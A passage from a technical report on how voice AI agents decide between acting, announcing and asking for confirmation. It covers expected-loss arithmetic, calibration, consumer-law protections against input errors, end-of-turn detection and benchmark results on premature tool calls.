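
If the agent acts at once, its expected loss is *p* × *C*. If it asks first, it always pays *q*, and it still loses *C* when the request is wrong and the customer fails to notice, which happens with probability *p* × (1 − *d*). The expected loss from asking is therefore *q* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *C*. Subtracting one from the other shows that asking is better when

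*p* × *d* × *C* > *q*.

The left side is the loss that the question prevents on average, and the right side is its price.

For the £400 transfer, we can use invented but plausible numbers. Suppose the agent gets the payee or the amount wrong in 4% of transfers, and a question would catch 90% of those errors. If customers recover the full £400 in 85% of cases and lose it all in the rest, an error costs £60 on average. Asking the question then prevents an average loss of 0.04 × 0.9 × £60 = £2.16 per transfer, which is more than twenty times the cost of asking if that cost is £0.10.

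Asking the user to confirm a song choice, by contrast, isn't worthwhile, even with a higher error rate. If the agent picks the wrong song 10% of the time, a question would catch 90% of those mistakes, and a wrong song causes £0.05 worth of annoyance, then the question prevents an average loss of £0.0045, far less than the £0.10 cost of asking it.

Under the same rule, an agent can stop asking once its error rate falls below *q* / (*d* × *C*). For the transfer, this break-even rate is about 0.19%, or one mistake in 540. For the song, it is more than 100%, so no error rate would justify asking. A better recogniser would change the decision only for the transfer, and only if it cut errors by a factor of about twenty.

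The same sum works for announcing and waiting, with different values for *d* and *q*. An announcement costs less than a question because the customer needn't answer, but it catches fewer errors because some customers won't be listening or won't speak up in time. The table below assumes that an announcement costs £0.02 and catches half of all errors, while a question still costs £0.10 and catches 90%. The middle row is a restaurant booking with an error rate of 5% and an average cost of £2 per error, mostly the trouble of phoning to change the booking.

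| Action | Expected loss if the agent acts at once | If it announces and waits | If it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer (*p* = 0.04, *C* = £60) | £2.40 | £1.22 | **£0.34** |
| Booking (*p* = 0.05, *C* = £2) | £0.10 | **£0.07** | £0.11 |
| Song (*p* = 0.1, *C* = £0.05) | **£0.005** | £0.0225 | £0.1005 |

Each response is best for one of the actions. The margin for the booking is only a few pence, so modest changes to the assumptions would change which response is best. For the transfer, by contrast, asking would still be best if errors were ten times rarer, at 0.4%.

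*C* is the hardest number to estimate. It has to include losses to the customer and anyone else affected, such as the restaurant that turned people away. If a company counted only what it pays out itself, a wrong transfer that the bank never refunds would appear to cost nothing. *C* is also an average, so it has to include rare disasters. If one wrong transfer in a thousand costs someone a house deposit of £30,000, that adds £30 to *C*. Paek and Horvitz suggest getting such values from users, through experiments or direct assessment.

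The values of *d* and *q* depend on how the agent phrases the question and how often customers hear it. People who confirm twenty things a day stop listening to the questions, which lowers *d* for the important ones. The rule treats each question as independent, so it tends to produce slightly too many.

### When the agent's confidence is wrong

All this requires knowing *p*, but in practice the agent has only a confidence score. The rule works only if that score is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the agent is right. For example, about 96% of the transfers given 96% confidence should be correct.

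Suppose the agent reports 99.9% confidence in its transfers but is right only 96% of the time. It sets *p* at 0.001, calculates that a question would prevent only £0.054 of loss, and sends the money without asking. Over 10,000 transfers, 400 would be wrong. Questions would have caught 360 of those and prevented £21,600 in losses, for £1,000 worth of customers' time. The agent applied the formula correctly to a false value of *p*, and nothing in its own records would look unusual.

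Underconfidence does less damage than overconfidence. If the agent estimated that it got 30% of restaurant bookings wrong when the true figure was 5%, it would ask about all of them, and each question would cost about a penny more than it saved. Customers would find the agent fussy and complain, which would give the developer a reason to check the confidence scores.

A speech recogniser's confidence is also not enough to estimate *p*, because it covers only whether the customer said "Dan". The transfer can still be wrong because the customer has two contacts called Dan, or because the next words will be "no, to Dana". Suppose the agent is 99% likely to have the words right, 98% likely to have the right person given those words, and 97% likely to have heard the whole request. Multiplying these gives a 94% chance that the transfer is correct, so *p* is about 6%, compared with 1% based on the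 recogniser alone. Paek and Horvitz modelled several levels for this reason. Their system estimated separately whether the user was addressing it, whether it had identified the words, and whether it had understood the goal. It could recognise every word a lecturer said and still conclude that the lecturer was talking to the audience.

The system also adjusted its scores based on experience. One part inferred the user's goal, and another monitored whether the user was paying attention and whether the words had come through. If the first part reported high confidence while the second reported a problem, and the user then kept correcting the result, the system revised its estimate of the monitoring part's reliability. It also became less likely to treat the inferred goal as correct in the same circumstances. In one example with repeated corrections, it first favored asking for confirmation,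 then switched after the third turn to setting the task aside to find out what was going wrong.

That helps with errors that people correct aloud, but not with the ones they let pass. Silence is poor evidence that the agent was right, so a developer who counts only corrections will underestimate *p*. A better check is to listen to recordings of a sample of completed actions and compare what the customer wanted with what the agent did. Grouping the sample by confidence score shows whether actions scored at 99% are correct 99% of the time.

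A developer needs a large sample before letting the agent stop asking about transfers. A standard rule of thumb is that a developer who finds no errors in *n* cases can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below the break-even figure of 0.19%, the developer would need about 1,600 transfers without a mistake, and would have to repeat the test after each change of model. Published tests are little help because, as Xu and colleagues find, neither spoken-reasoning nor tool-use benchmarks establish whether a voice agent's confidence is calibrated when the audio is unclear.

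When an action is irreversible and a mistake would have serious consequences, it is safer for the agent to ask for confirmation regardless of its confidence score. The score can still determine what the agent asks about, such as the name when the name is doubtful. When a mistake would matter less, an inaccurate score does little harm, so the agent can use it to choose between acting, announcing the action and asking first.

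### The legal minimum

Three laws from around 2000 give some protection to people who make a mistake when dealing with an automated system. Their drafters were thinking mainly of typed orders, and the laws differ on what a chance to correct an error involves.

In the United States, Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 lets an individual avoid the effect of an error made while dealing with another party's "electronic agent" if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The term is broad enough to include an ordinary web form. The individual must promptly report the error and say that they didn't intend to be bound by it, take reasonable steps to return whatever they received, and not have benefited from what they received. A company can't remove this right in its terms and conditions. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic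 AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Act.

The Act's official commentary gives two examples of an adequate opportunity: a screen that shows everything the person has entered before they submit it, and a confirmation sent back to the person, who has to accept it before the transaction completes. Explicit confirmation is the closest spoken equivalent of both. An announcement followed by a pause is an opportunity in the ordinary sense of the word, but in both examples the person has to do something before the order goes through. A company that relies on a two-second pause is therefore taking a legal risk that it could avoid by asking for confirmation.

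Spoken orders probably fall under the Act. It defines an electronic record as information created, sent, received or stored electronically in a retrievable form. A recorded call or saved transcript fits that definition, and according to the commentary, a voice on an answering machine could serve as a signature. Both sides must also have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer this from the circumstances.

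Article 14 of the United Nations' 2005 Electronic Communications Convention has a similar structure but a narrower remedy. If a person makes an input error and the automated system gives them no chance to correct it, they may withdraw the part of the message that contains the error. They must notify the other party as soon as possible after learning of the mistake, and must not have received any material benefit from the goods or services.

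Few customers of a voice agent could use this rule. UNCITRAL (2026), the UN commission that drafts model commercial laws, explains that the Convention covers only contracts between parties in different countries. It also excludes purchases for personal, family or household purposes. Speech seems to qualify within those limits, because the Convention counts any statement, request or offer as a communication and defines an electronic message by how the information travels, without requiring anyone to type it. In May 2026, UNCITRAL's secretariat included the same rule in a draft that would combine its texts on electronic commerce into one. The draft would apply to commercial activities generally, so a country that adopted it could extend the rule to domestic contracts.

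In the European Union, Article 11(2) of the E-Commerce Directive of 2000 requires sellers to give customers "appropriate, effective and accessible technical means" to identify and correct input errors before placing an order. Businesses may agree between themselves to waive this requirement, but consumers can't. The Directive leaves the consequences of not complying to national law. In the United Kingdom, which kept its version after leaving the EU, a customer may cancel the contract if the seller didn't provide these means, unless a court orders otherwise.

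Unlike a customer on a website, a caller cannot see the order, so they can "identify" a mistake only if the agent says the details aloud. An agent that replies only "All done" fails this test, even if it accepts corrections. An announcement and a pause could meet the requirement if the agent names the items and quantities, the pause is long enough for the caller to respond, and the system applies any correction to the order.

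The article covers speech more clearly than it covers phone calls. It applies to services provided "by electronic means", and the EU's list of services that fall outside that phrase includes those provided by voice telephony. An order spoken through an app is therefore more clearly covered than one phoned in to a restaurant. But the list groups telephone services with others that don't use electronic processing systems, and an AI agent does use them, so the exclusion may not apply to its calls. A seller might also try to argue that a call falls under the exemption for contracts made entirely by email or "equivalent individual communications". Reading back an order takes only a few seconds, so a designer would be unwise to rely on either the exclusion or the exemption.

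### Newer rules on automated contracts

The older laws cover the customer's mistakes, and more recent ones also cover the machine's mistakes and customers who have their own agent.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL adopted in 2024, has legal force only where a country has enacted it. Under article 7, an automated system's actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to take them, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure for attribution. An unexpected result alone doesn't change this. UNCITRAL's guide to the law starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its own system produces.

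Article 8, which countries may leave out, limits this. The other party can't rely on an automated action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. If an airline's agent offers a £400 ticket for £4, the airline might not be bound by the sale because the customer ought to have realised that something was wrong. The article covers errors in programming and transmission as well as unpredictable AI output, but not input errors by people, which the guide leaves to article 14 of the Convention.

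The European Law Institute, an independent non-profit organisation, has drafted rules for agents that work for consumers. Its fellows adopted them in April 2025 (European Law Institute, *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). The rules are proposals for legislators and are not yet binding. Under article 6, a company that supplies a digital assistant must make it obtain the consumer's confirmation, make it give the consumer a chance to object, or let the consumer opt out entirely. The first two options closely match asking and announcing. Article 22 limits the consumer's responsibility when the assistant departs from what they could reasonably expect.

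The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises an event where the proposals drew criticism. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that some provisions might be rigid enough to hold back innovation. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, asked whether it was fair to make traders bear the consequences of a stranger's unpredictable assistant. A trader who receives a normal-looking order cannot know that the assistant misheard it. Work on contracts between businesses is at an earlier stage. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) was still circulating as an unapproved draft in May.

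### A misheard order

Suppose an office manager phones a caterer whose voice agent takes orders. The manager wants fifteen lunches at £9 each, and the caterer's system records fifty. The agent says "Thanks, that's ordered" and hangs up. Who bears the loss depends largely on where the error arose.

If the manager said "fifty" by mistake, this is an input error that the agent gave no chance to correct. Under the American Act, the manager could avoid the order by reporting the mistake promptly and following the caterer's instructions about returning the food, but would lose that right by serving the lunches to colleagues first. If the caterer were in another country that had joined the Convention, the manager could withdraw the number.

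If the manager said "fifteen" and the agent misheard, section 10's protection for individuals doesn't apply, because the commentary treats an error by the electronic agent as a system error. The ordinary law of mistake and the parties' contract would govern, unless the two sides had agreed on a procedure for detecting such errors. Article 14 also fits badly, because the person made no error. The manager's position may be stronger here, because they never ordered fifty lunches. But the transcript reads "fifty" whether the manager said it or the agent misheard. Only the audio can show which happened, and a company that keeps transcripts but deletes recordings loses that evidence.

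The result changes again if the manager's own assistant misheard and placed the order on the caterer's website. Under the Model Law, the order counts as the manager's, since the manager used the assistant to make it. Article 8 would help the manager only if the caterer should have known something was wrong. Fifty lunches is a normal order for a caterer, though five thousand might not be. The Model Law leaves any claim against the assistant's supplier to other laws. The European Law Institute's proposals would give more protection, but only to consumers.

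In all three versions, the agent would probably have exposed the mistake by asking, "Fifty lunches, £450. Shall I place the order?" The cost rule also favours asking. If the agent confuses numbers in 2% of orders, the question catches 90% of those errors, and the surplus food costs £315, then asking costs ten pence per order and prevents an average loss of £5.67.

The law and the cost rule can conflict on small orders. At the same error rate, a question about a £3 coffee prevents about five pence of loss, so under the cost rule the agent shouldn't ask. But Article 11(2) has no minimum order value, so a European café's agent would still need to name the coffee and give the customer time to object before placing the order.

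## Holding an action until the user has finished speaking

Every protection described so far depends on the agent waiting for the end of the request. Asking "Four hundred pounds to Dan?" helps little while the customer is still saying "no, to Dana", and the agent should hear the whole request even before playing a song. Holding a tool call in a queue is easier than knowing when to release it, because the release depends on the agent's estimate of when the user has finished speaking (the endpoint), which may be wrong.

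### How systems detect the end of a turn

Silence timers vary in length. *Heartbeat Thinking* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sets the timer at 0.8 seconds for a voice agent that works while the user talks. *Jarvis* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) sets it at 1.1 seconds in the speech recogniser of a system that manages background tasks during a conversation.

No silence threshold cleanly separates a finished turn from a pause. After a finished turn, a listener with a reply ready can end the silence, but a pause within a turn lasts until the speaker has remembered a name, found a card or chosen between two dates. Such pauses can be long, which helps explain why Levinson and Torreira found them longer on average than the gaps between turns.

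A customer who has finished speaking to a voice agent stays silent until it answers, so a finished request and an unfinished one sound the same for the first 0.8 seconds of silence. *Speculative End-Turn Detector for Efficient Speech Chatbot Assistant* (2025) treats pause length as an unreliable guide to whether a speaker has finished.

Other detectors use the words, the sound of the voice, or both. *Voice-Light* (2026) describes two influential examples: TurnGPT, which predicts from text whether a turn is complete, and Voice Activity Projection, which predicts from audio who will speak next. Combining text and audio can help, but it doesn't always. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which adding text to a detector increased the number of premature endpoints. This may be because the words can look complete when the speaker's voice suggests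 that more is coming.

Wang and colleagues trained a small add-on to a full-duplex model that chooses, once a second, between listening, answering directly and passing the request to a slower model. They cut each training recording at several points and labelled a version "listen" if it ended before the request was complete. The add-on keeps listening unless it gives one of the other choices a probability of at least 0.8. It made the right choice at the right time in 162 of 164 cases kept out of training, typically 0.16 seconds after the request ended. However, the speech was synthetic and the team wrote the scripts, so the result is weak evidence of how the add-on would handle callers who hesitate in ways the scripts didn't include.

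Voice agents that stay quiet through more of a user's pauses usually take longer to reply. *D2* (2026) presents a method for converting turn-based speech models into full-duplex ones that process audio in chunks. With 80-millisecond chunks, a converted Qwen3-Omni model replied 0.52 seconds after the user finished but stayed quiet through only 21% of pauses. With 1,040-millisecond chunks, it stayed quiet through 62% but took 1.38 seconds to reply.

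This trade-off varies between models. LLaMA-Omni 2, converted in the same way, stayed quiet through 69–78% of pauses, whatever the chunk size. MiniCPM-o 4.5 stayed quiet through 91%, but failed to take its turn after almost a quarter of completed requests. A developer comparing detectors therefore needs each one's delay, false alarms and missed endings, measured at the same setting.

### What each mistake costs, and to whom

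A late endpoint makes every customer wait slightly longer on every turn, while an early one causes much more trouble for a few customers. They have to stop, listen to an irrelevant reply and start again, and if the endpoint also released a tool call, they may have to undo the resulting action.

An early endpoint can do harm even when the customer makes no mistake. Suppose someone says "Send Dana four hundred", pauses, and adds "and fifty pounds". The first part is a complete instruction to pay the wrong amount. The customer isn't correcting anything, so they don't say "no" or "I mean", which would alert the agent.

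People who stutter are especially likely to encounter this error. A block can silence a speaker who is still trying to produce a word, and a silence timer can't distinguish that from the end of speech. Many people who stutter replace difficult words with easier ones, but they can't replace a payee's name or an account number. People speaking a second language also need time to find words and sometimes to translate numbers. A silence threshold that suits fluent native speakers makes both groups repeat themselves and exposes them to more wrong actions.

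An average cut-off rate can hide the fact that some callers are cut off often. Suppose that 95% of a hypothetical bank's callers pause for longer than the threshold in 2% of their turns, and the other 5% do so in 40%. The overall cut-off rate is 3.9%, which looks tolerable. But in a ten-turn call, a caller in the larger group has about an 18% chance of being cut off at least once, while a caller in the smaller group is cut off four times on average. The bank should look at the rate for individual callers as well as the average.

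Raising the threshold by 0.7 seconds for everyone would add seven seconds to that ten-turn call. Lengthening the wait only for callers the agent has already cut off once, or offering a saved setting for a longer wait, would add less delay overall. The agent can also use a short threshold for speaking and a longer one for actions that change something, because a payment made too early can lose the caller money, while an early "mm-hm" or "Sure" is only a nuisance.

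### Predicting the end before it comes

An agent that could foresee the end of a turn, as people do, could prepare its reply during the speech and make up for time spent waiting. Udupa, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint Anticipation for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue*, trained a model to forecast from the audio whether the user will finish within a set horizon, which ranged from 0.32 to 2.56 seconds. They then added it to an open-source cascaded system called Unmute, with the horizon at 0.96 seconds. It works like this:

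1. Every 80 milliseconds, the model estimates the probability that the turn will end within the horizon.
2. When the probability passes a threshold, the language model drafts the first few words of a reply from the partial transcript. The synthesiser turns them into audio, which the system stores without playing.
3. If Unmute's usual detector confirms the end of the turn within the horizon, the stored audio plays at once. The language model continues the reply using the full transcript.
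4. If the user keeps talking, the system discards the draft the next time it forecasts an ending.

This cut the average delay from 1,195 to 690 milliseconds but required 28.4% more speculative computation, according to Udupa and colleagues. That percentage is the number of premature forecasts divided by the maximum possible in turns of that length, so it doesn't mean that server costs rise by 28.4%.

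Premature forecasts are common. At one setting with a horizon of 0.64 seconds, 66% of turns contained at least one forecast that came too soon. When a forecast only prompts the agent to prepare audio, a premature one wastes some computing on half a sentence that the user never hears. If the same forecast released a payment, the money would leave well before the user finished speaking in about two-thirds of turns. Negi and colleagues distinguish between predicting that the turn is about to pass to another speaker and deciding whether to take it. Deciding to move money needs stronger evidence than either.

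The forecasts were better for task-oriented calls than for open conversation, which makes them more useful for booking and banking agents. But self-corrections are hard to predict because the speaker may not have planned them.

### Six systems and a hundred recordings

Many tests of voice agents use synthetic callers, whose hesitations are scripted. For *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead recorded 12 people making 100 requests, mostly on the built-in microphones of everyday devices. They gave the speakers a situation and let them phrase the request themselves. The tasks covered travel, finance, housing and online shopping, and the harder ones needed several tool calls in sequence, such as finding a flight and then booking it.

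The tools were mock versions that returned fixed results instantly, so any delay came from the voice system. To pass a task, a system had to call exactly the expected tools with every argument correct. GPT-4o judged the arguments, accepting harmless differences such as "Vegas" for "Las Vegas". The team labelled the recordings for five kinds of disfluency:

- Fillers are sounds such as "um".
- Pauses are silences within the request.
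- Hesitations combine fillers with repeated words.
- False starts abandon one request for another.
- Self-corrections change a detail partway through.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that each system passed. The last column gives the percentage of tool calls made before the user had finished speaking. Lin and colleagues don't report this figure for the cascaded system.

| System | All tasks | Fillers | Pauses | Hesitations | False starts | Self-corrections | Early calls |
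|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60 | 62.1 | 55.6 | 70 | 66.7 | 58.8 | 10.8 |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54 | 58.6 | 50.0 | 60 | 58.3 | 35.3 | 16.9 |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49 | 62.1 | 44.4 | 60 | 41.7 | 47.1 | 17.9 |
| Cascaded (Whisper, GPT-4o, speech synthesis) | 45 | 44.8 | 44.4 | 60 | 50.0 | 17.6 | Not reported |
| Grok | 43 | 48.3 | 33.3 | 50 | 58.3 | 29.4 | 41.6 |
| Ultravox | 41 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 50 | 25.0 | 35.3 | 23.2 |

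Self-corrections were the weakest category for three of the six systems, and even GPT-Realtime failed on more than 40% of them. Lin and colleagues suggest that systems settle on the details of a call before the correction arrives, and don't keep provisional details separate from confirmed ones. The last column partly supports this, since GPT-Realtime made the fewest early calls and handled corrections best, while Grok made the most and did poorly. But Ultravox and Gemini Live 3.1 scored the same on corrections despite different rates of early calling, and five systems are too few to establish a pattern.

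The groups of recordings are also small. The benchmark contains 21 scenarios with self-corrections, but the published percentages fit a group of 17, of which GPT-Realtime passed ten and the cascaded system three. That gap is large enough to take seriously, but a gap of one or two recordings would not be.

Calling tools early and speaking early were separate faults. Grok called tools early in 41.6% of cases but interrupted users in only 25.5%, because it often worked silently while they finished. Ultravox called tools early about half as often as Grok but interrupted 47.9% of the time, typically with a phrase such as "Let me check on that". A test that measured only interruptions would rate Grok as better at waiting than Ultravox, even though Grok was more likely to act before the user had finished.

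Gemini Live 3.1 gave no spoken response to 22 of the recordings, but it still called tools in 86% of those cases. A customer who heard nothing and repeated the request could end up with two orders.

The 12 speakers included non-native speakers with Korean and Russian backgrounds. Lin and colleagues don't break the results down by speaker, so their test can't show how much more often the systems failed people who paused longer. They also don't mention any speakers who stutter.

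### When Rome becomes Milan

In one of the hardest recordings, a caller asks about flights to Rome on 1 June, then changes the city to Milan and the date to 3 June in the same turn. The table shows when each system made its first tool call and whether the call's arguments were right.

| System | First tool call | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 2.47 seconds before the caller finished | Wrong |
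| Gemini Live 3.1 | 2.27 seconds before | Wrong: kept Rome |
| Ultravox | 0.18 seconds before | Right |
| Cascaded | 1.79 seconds after | Wrong: kept Rome |
| GPT-Realtime | 2.55 seconds after | Right |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 4.23 seconds after | Right |

Gemini Live 3.1 searched for flights to Rome while the caller was still making the correction, and never replaced that search. In another task, with three clear requests and no corrections, acting early helped it finish in 3.92 seconds, while GPT-Realtime took 9.20.

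The cascaded system waited until the caller had finished and still used Rome. According to Lin and colleagues, the speech recogniser had already finalised its transcript of the first version, so the correction never reached the language model. Holding a tool call prevents this error only if the words spoken during the hold also reach the component that writes the call.

Ultravox had the right arguments by the end, but it began talking about updating a passport number 1.36 seconds before the caller finished. Only GPT-Realtime got the tools, the arguments and the spoken reply right.

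It was reasonable for the agent to search for Rome before the customer had finished speaking, because a search is read-only, but it should not have kept the result. If it had used that result to make a booking, the customer would have had a ticket to the wrong city.

### Scores since April

The models in that test were current in April 2026. Later papers reuse the recordings but change the judge, the prompts or the matching rule, so it is safest to compare scores only within the same paper.

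Wang and colleagues report 69% for Jarvis, compared with the published 60% for GPT-Realtime. On self-corrections, Jarvis scored 64.7% and GPT-Realtime 58.8%, a difference of one recording out of 17. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) reran GPT-Realtime in *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* and got 61%. They got 65% from Gemini 3.5 Flash, which they ran turn by turn so that it could not call a tool early. Zhang and colleagues, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, got 75% from a cascaded system that did nothing until the user had finished speaking.

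Stricter marking lowers the scores. *DuplexAgent-RSI* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) required every argument to match the expected text exactly, and its best system had a pass rate of 49%. NVIDIA's VoiceChat model passed 16% under that rule, while Wang and colleagues list it at 33%. Yet *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) reports a score of 82.5% for choosing the right tools. So the model usually identifies a transfer request correctly but gets the payee or the amount wrong, and those are the details that people correct.

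Cascaded and turn-based systems did well in these later tests, so waiting for the whole request no longer seems to reduce accuracy. But it doesn't guarantee accuracy, since one of the waiting systems in Zhang and colleagues' comparison had a pass rate of only 43% when a different language model wrote the replies. None of these papers reports GPT-Live's score on the recordings.

Hu and colleagues' own system passed 48%, but it uses an idea worth borrowing. When a request needs a tool, the voice model first says something like "Let me pull that up", which takes about a second. The transcript goes to the backend only after that phrase ends, so the speech recogniser has time to catch up. However, the voice model often speaks during the user's pauses, and it interrupted in 51% of the recordings.

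### Preparing a call without running it

Waiting for the end of a turn needn't mean doing nothing until then. A speculative call is a tool call that the agent prepares or runs before the user has finished, knowing that it may have to discard it. Hooper and colleagues, whose division of tools into those that read and those that change something appeared earlier, built a system that handles the two differently:

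1. The transcript reaches the language model in fragments, six words at a time in one of their tests.
2. After each fragment, the model reasons briefly. It then either writes a numbered tool call or pauses for more information. It may give a final answer only once it has the full request.
3. A separate task manager runs read-only calls immediately and holds the rest.
4. If later words change the request, the model writes a new version of the call under the same number, or removes the call altogether. The manager discards any outdated result that the model hasn't yet seen, and cancels calls that depended on it.
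5. The manager releases the held calls when two conditions are met. The last fragment of the request must have arrived, and the model must then either write a call with a higher number than any before or pause. Either step implies that it has finished editing the earlier calls.

Hooper and colleagues call this last step the commit point. In this report, a payment's commit point comes slightly later, when the bank moves the money.

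A held call that the model changes or removes never runs in its old form. This would have solved the Rome problem if the model had registered the correction. The search for Rome could have run early, the search for Milan would have replaced it, and any booking would have waited. But the first condition depends on detecting the end of the request. If the detector mistakes a pause for the end, the manager will release the held calls before the user has finished.

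The team tested the method on questions that need several web searches and on personal-assistant tasks of the kind a laptop user might request. With OpenAI's realtime model, the average delay on the search questions fell from 4.5 to 3.6 seconds, and accuracy fell from 71.6% to 71.0%. On the assistant tasks, the delay fell from 7.6 to 4.4 seconds, and accuracy fell from 54.9% to 53.2%. Two small open models that the team trained for this became 1.6 to 2.2 times as fast and lost 1.1 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

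Those tests used written requests, with timings taken from synthetic speech. For a harder test, 24 contributors spoke their own requests, with fillers, clarifications and changes of mind. The team kept 177 of the recordings.

| Model | Accuracy when waiting for the full request | Accuracy with speculative calls | Delay when waiting (seconds) | Delay with speculative calls (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
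| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0% | 13.6% | 9.3 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.2% | 15.3% | 5.6 | 9.3 |

On natural speech, speculation made both models less accurate and slower, partly because they got stuck repeating the same actions. Both models are very small and did badly even when they waited, and the delays were measured on only ten recordings. Hooper and colleagues didn't report results for OpenAI's model on this set, so a stronger model might cope much better. But voice agents will hear natural speech, so a developer should try speculative calls on recordings of real customers before counting on the speed-up.

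### Results that outlive the request

In Hooper and colleagues' system, new words interrupt the model, so it may never finish writing a long tool call. Zhang and colleagues' Heartbeat Thinking instead starts a new run of the model every half-second and lets earlier runs finish, with at most two running at once. Each run reads the latest transcript and the results so far. When the user stops speaking, a second model takes over, checks the early work against the full request, and makes any missing calls.

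On the recordings from Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, the system's first correct tool call started on average 4.37 seconds before the user finished speaking. Its final spoken answer began 4.39 seconds after the user finished, compared with 8.08 seconds for the fastest system that waited. In 70.6% of the recordings with an explicit revision, the system made a corrected call before the user stopped speaking.

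A corrected call does not remove the effects of the first one. In one recording, the system put a $99.99 coffee maker in the customer's cart before hearing that the budget was $50. It then searched again and found one for $40. It told the customer that the cheaper machine was in the cart, but gave the total as $99.99. Across the benchmark, 4.0% of recordings ended with an answer based on wrong or outdated results, even though the system had made a call with the right arguments.

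The coffee maker example has two faults that need different fixes. Adding an item changes the cart, so a rule that held calls that make changes would have kept the expensive machine out. Holding those calls would not have prevented the muddled answer, because a read-only search can also leave an outdated result behind. To prevent that, the system has to label each result with the version of the request it belongs to and reject results whose version has been replaced.

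Jarvis does this, and it applies a similar check before acting. A background worker records the state of the conversation when it makes a plan. Before the plan runs, ordinary code compares that record with the current conversation. If the user has since changed an order number, for example, the worker has to plan again. When the recogniser has detected speech but not yet confirmed it, the plan runs only if a quick check finds the new words clearly unrelated.

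Wang and colleagues ran 80 scripted conversations three times each, with changes and interruptions timed to arrive while work was in progress. With every check in place, the system executed no outdated tool calls. Without the check on plans, it executed outdated calls in 72 of the 240 runs. The scripts supplied the correct interpretation of each change, so the results show that the check works once the system has understood a correction. They don't measure how often the system will understand one.

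### A setting in a commercial product

Developers can now buy part of this ready-made. In September 2026, Deepgram added a setting to its voice agent platform called `defer_until_eot` ("end of turn"), which holds a tool call until the user's turn is confirmed to be over. Deepgram's *Hold a function call until the user’s turn is confirmed* explains that its agents start preparing a reply before the speech recogniser has confirmed that the user is done. The platform already held back the audio until that confirmation, but it sent tool calls as soon as the language model wrote them. An agent could therefore stay silent but book an appointment based on a request the user was still making.

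With the setting on, the platform holds the tool call until the end of the user's turn is confirmed, and discards it if the user keeps speaking. The setting is off by default, and the developer has to turn it on for each tool. Existing agents therefore behave as before, and anyone who built a booking agent earlier should check whether its tools need the setting.

Holding one call doesn't delay the others, even those that come after it. Suppose an agent writes a call to pay Dan and then a call to text him that the money is on its way. If the developer has deferred only the payment, the text goes out immediately. A call that depends on a held one should wait with it, as in Hooper and colleagues' system. The deferral setting also applies to a whole tool, so if an "update booking" function can either correct a spelling or give up a room, the developer should defer all its calls or split it into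 two functions.

### The payment to Dana

In the earlier timeline, an agent with a 0.4-second silence threshold paid Dan at 3.0 seconds, just before the customer finished saying "no, to Dana". Suppose the 0.8 seconds between the agent's endpoint and the payment consisted of 0.6 seconds to prepare the call and 0.2 seconds for the bank's transfer.

Adding speculative calls to that agent without changing anything else would make it worse. The payment to Dan would be ready when the endpoint came at 2.2 seconds, and the agent would send it at 2.4 seconds, only 0.1 seconds after the customer starts to say "no" and correct the request.

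The next version keeps the 0.4-second threshold for speaking but releases a payment only after 1.2 seconds of silence. Any new speech restarts the count. As before, the timings are invented.

| Time (seconds) | Customer | Agent's read-only work and speech | Held payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–1.8 | "Send four hundred pounds to Dan" | Looks up Dan among the saved payees | £400 to Dan, prepared but not sent |
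| 2.2 | Silent | Starts preparing a reply | Still held: 0.4 seconds of silence |
| 2.3 | Begins "no, to Dana" | Discards the reply | Still held: count restarts |
| 3.1 | Finishes | Looks up Dana | Agent starts rewriting the call |
| 3.5 | Silent | Can say "One moment" | Still held: 0.4 seconds of silence |
| 3.7 | Silent | Has found Dana | £400 to Dana, under the same call number |
| 4.3 | Silent | Checks that the call matches the latest words | Released after 1.2 seconds of silence |
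| 4.5 | Silent | Reports the payment | *t*_commit: £400 goes to Dana |

This agent waits through more silence before acting than the slower agent in the earlier timeline, but the payment goes through 0.2 seconds sooner because the agent prepares it during the wait instead of afterward. The agent can also speak sooner, since its threshold for speech is half as long.

A payment to another person is final, so the agent should also ask the customer to confirm it. It can ask "Four hundred pounds to Dana?" as soon as the new call is ready, at 3.7 seconds, and hold the payment until the customer answers instead of timing the silence. For actions that are less serious but still awkward to undo, such as changing a restaurant booking, the silent wait may be enough.

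### Corrections that come too late to hold for

A 1.2-second wait would not have caught the "stage manager" correction at the family dinner, which came after two seconds of silence. The developer could set a longer wait, but each extra second delays every action of that kind and catches fewer corrections than the one before. Xu and colleagues note that keeping the endpoint separate from the decision to act makes a premature action easier to spot and, in principle, to retract. But this separation doesn't help the agent predict that a customer who has been quiet for two seconds is about to speak.

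Waiting longer doesn't help when the customer doesn't yet know that anything is wrong. The office manager ordered fifteen lunches, but the agent misheard the number, and the manager could object only after hearing the agent say "fifty".

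## Asking for confirmation and what it costs the conversation

Asking "Fifty lunches, £450. Shall I place the order?" adds a few seconds to the call, and on most calls the agent will have heard the number correctly. Designers therefore disagree about how often an agent should ask.

### How much evidence of understanding people want

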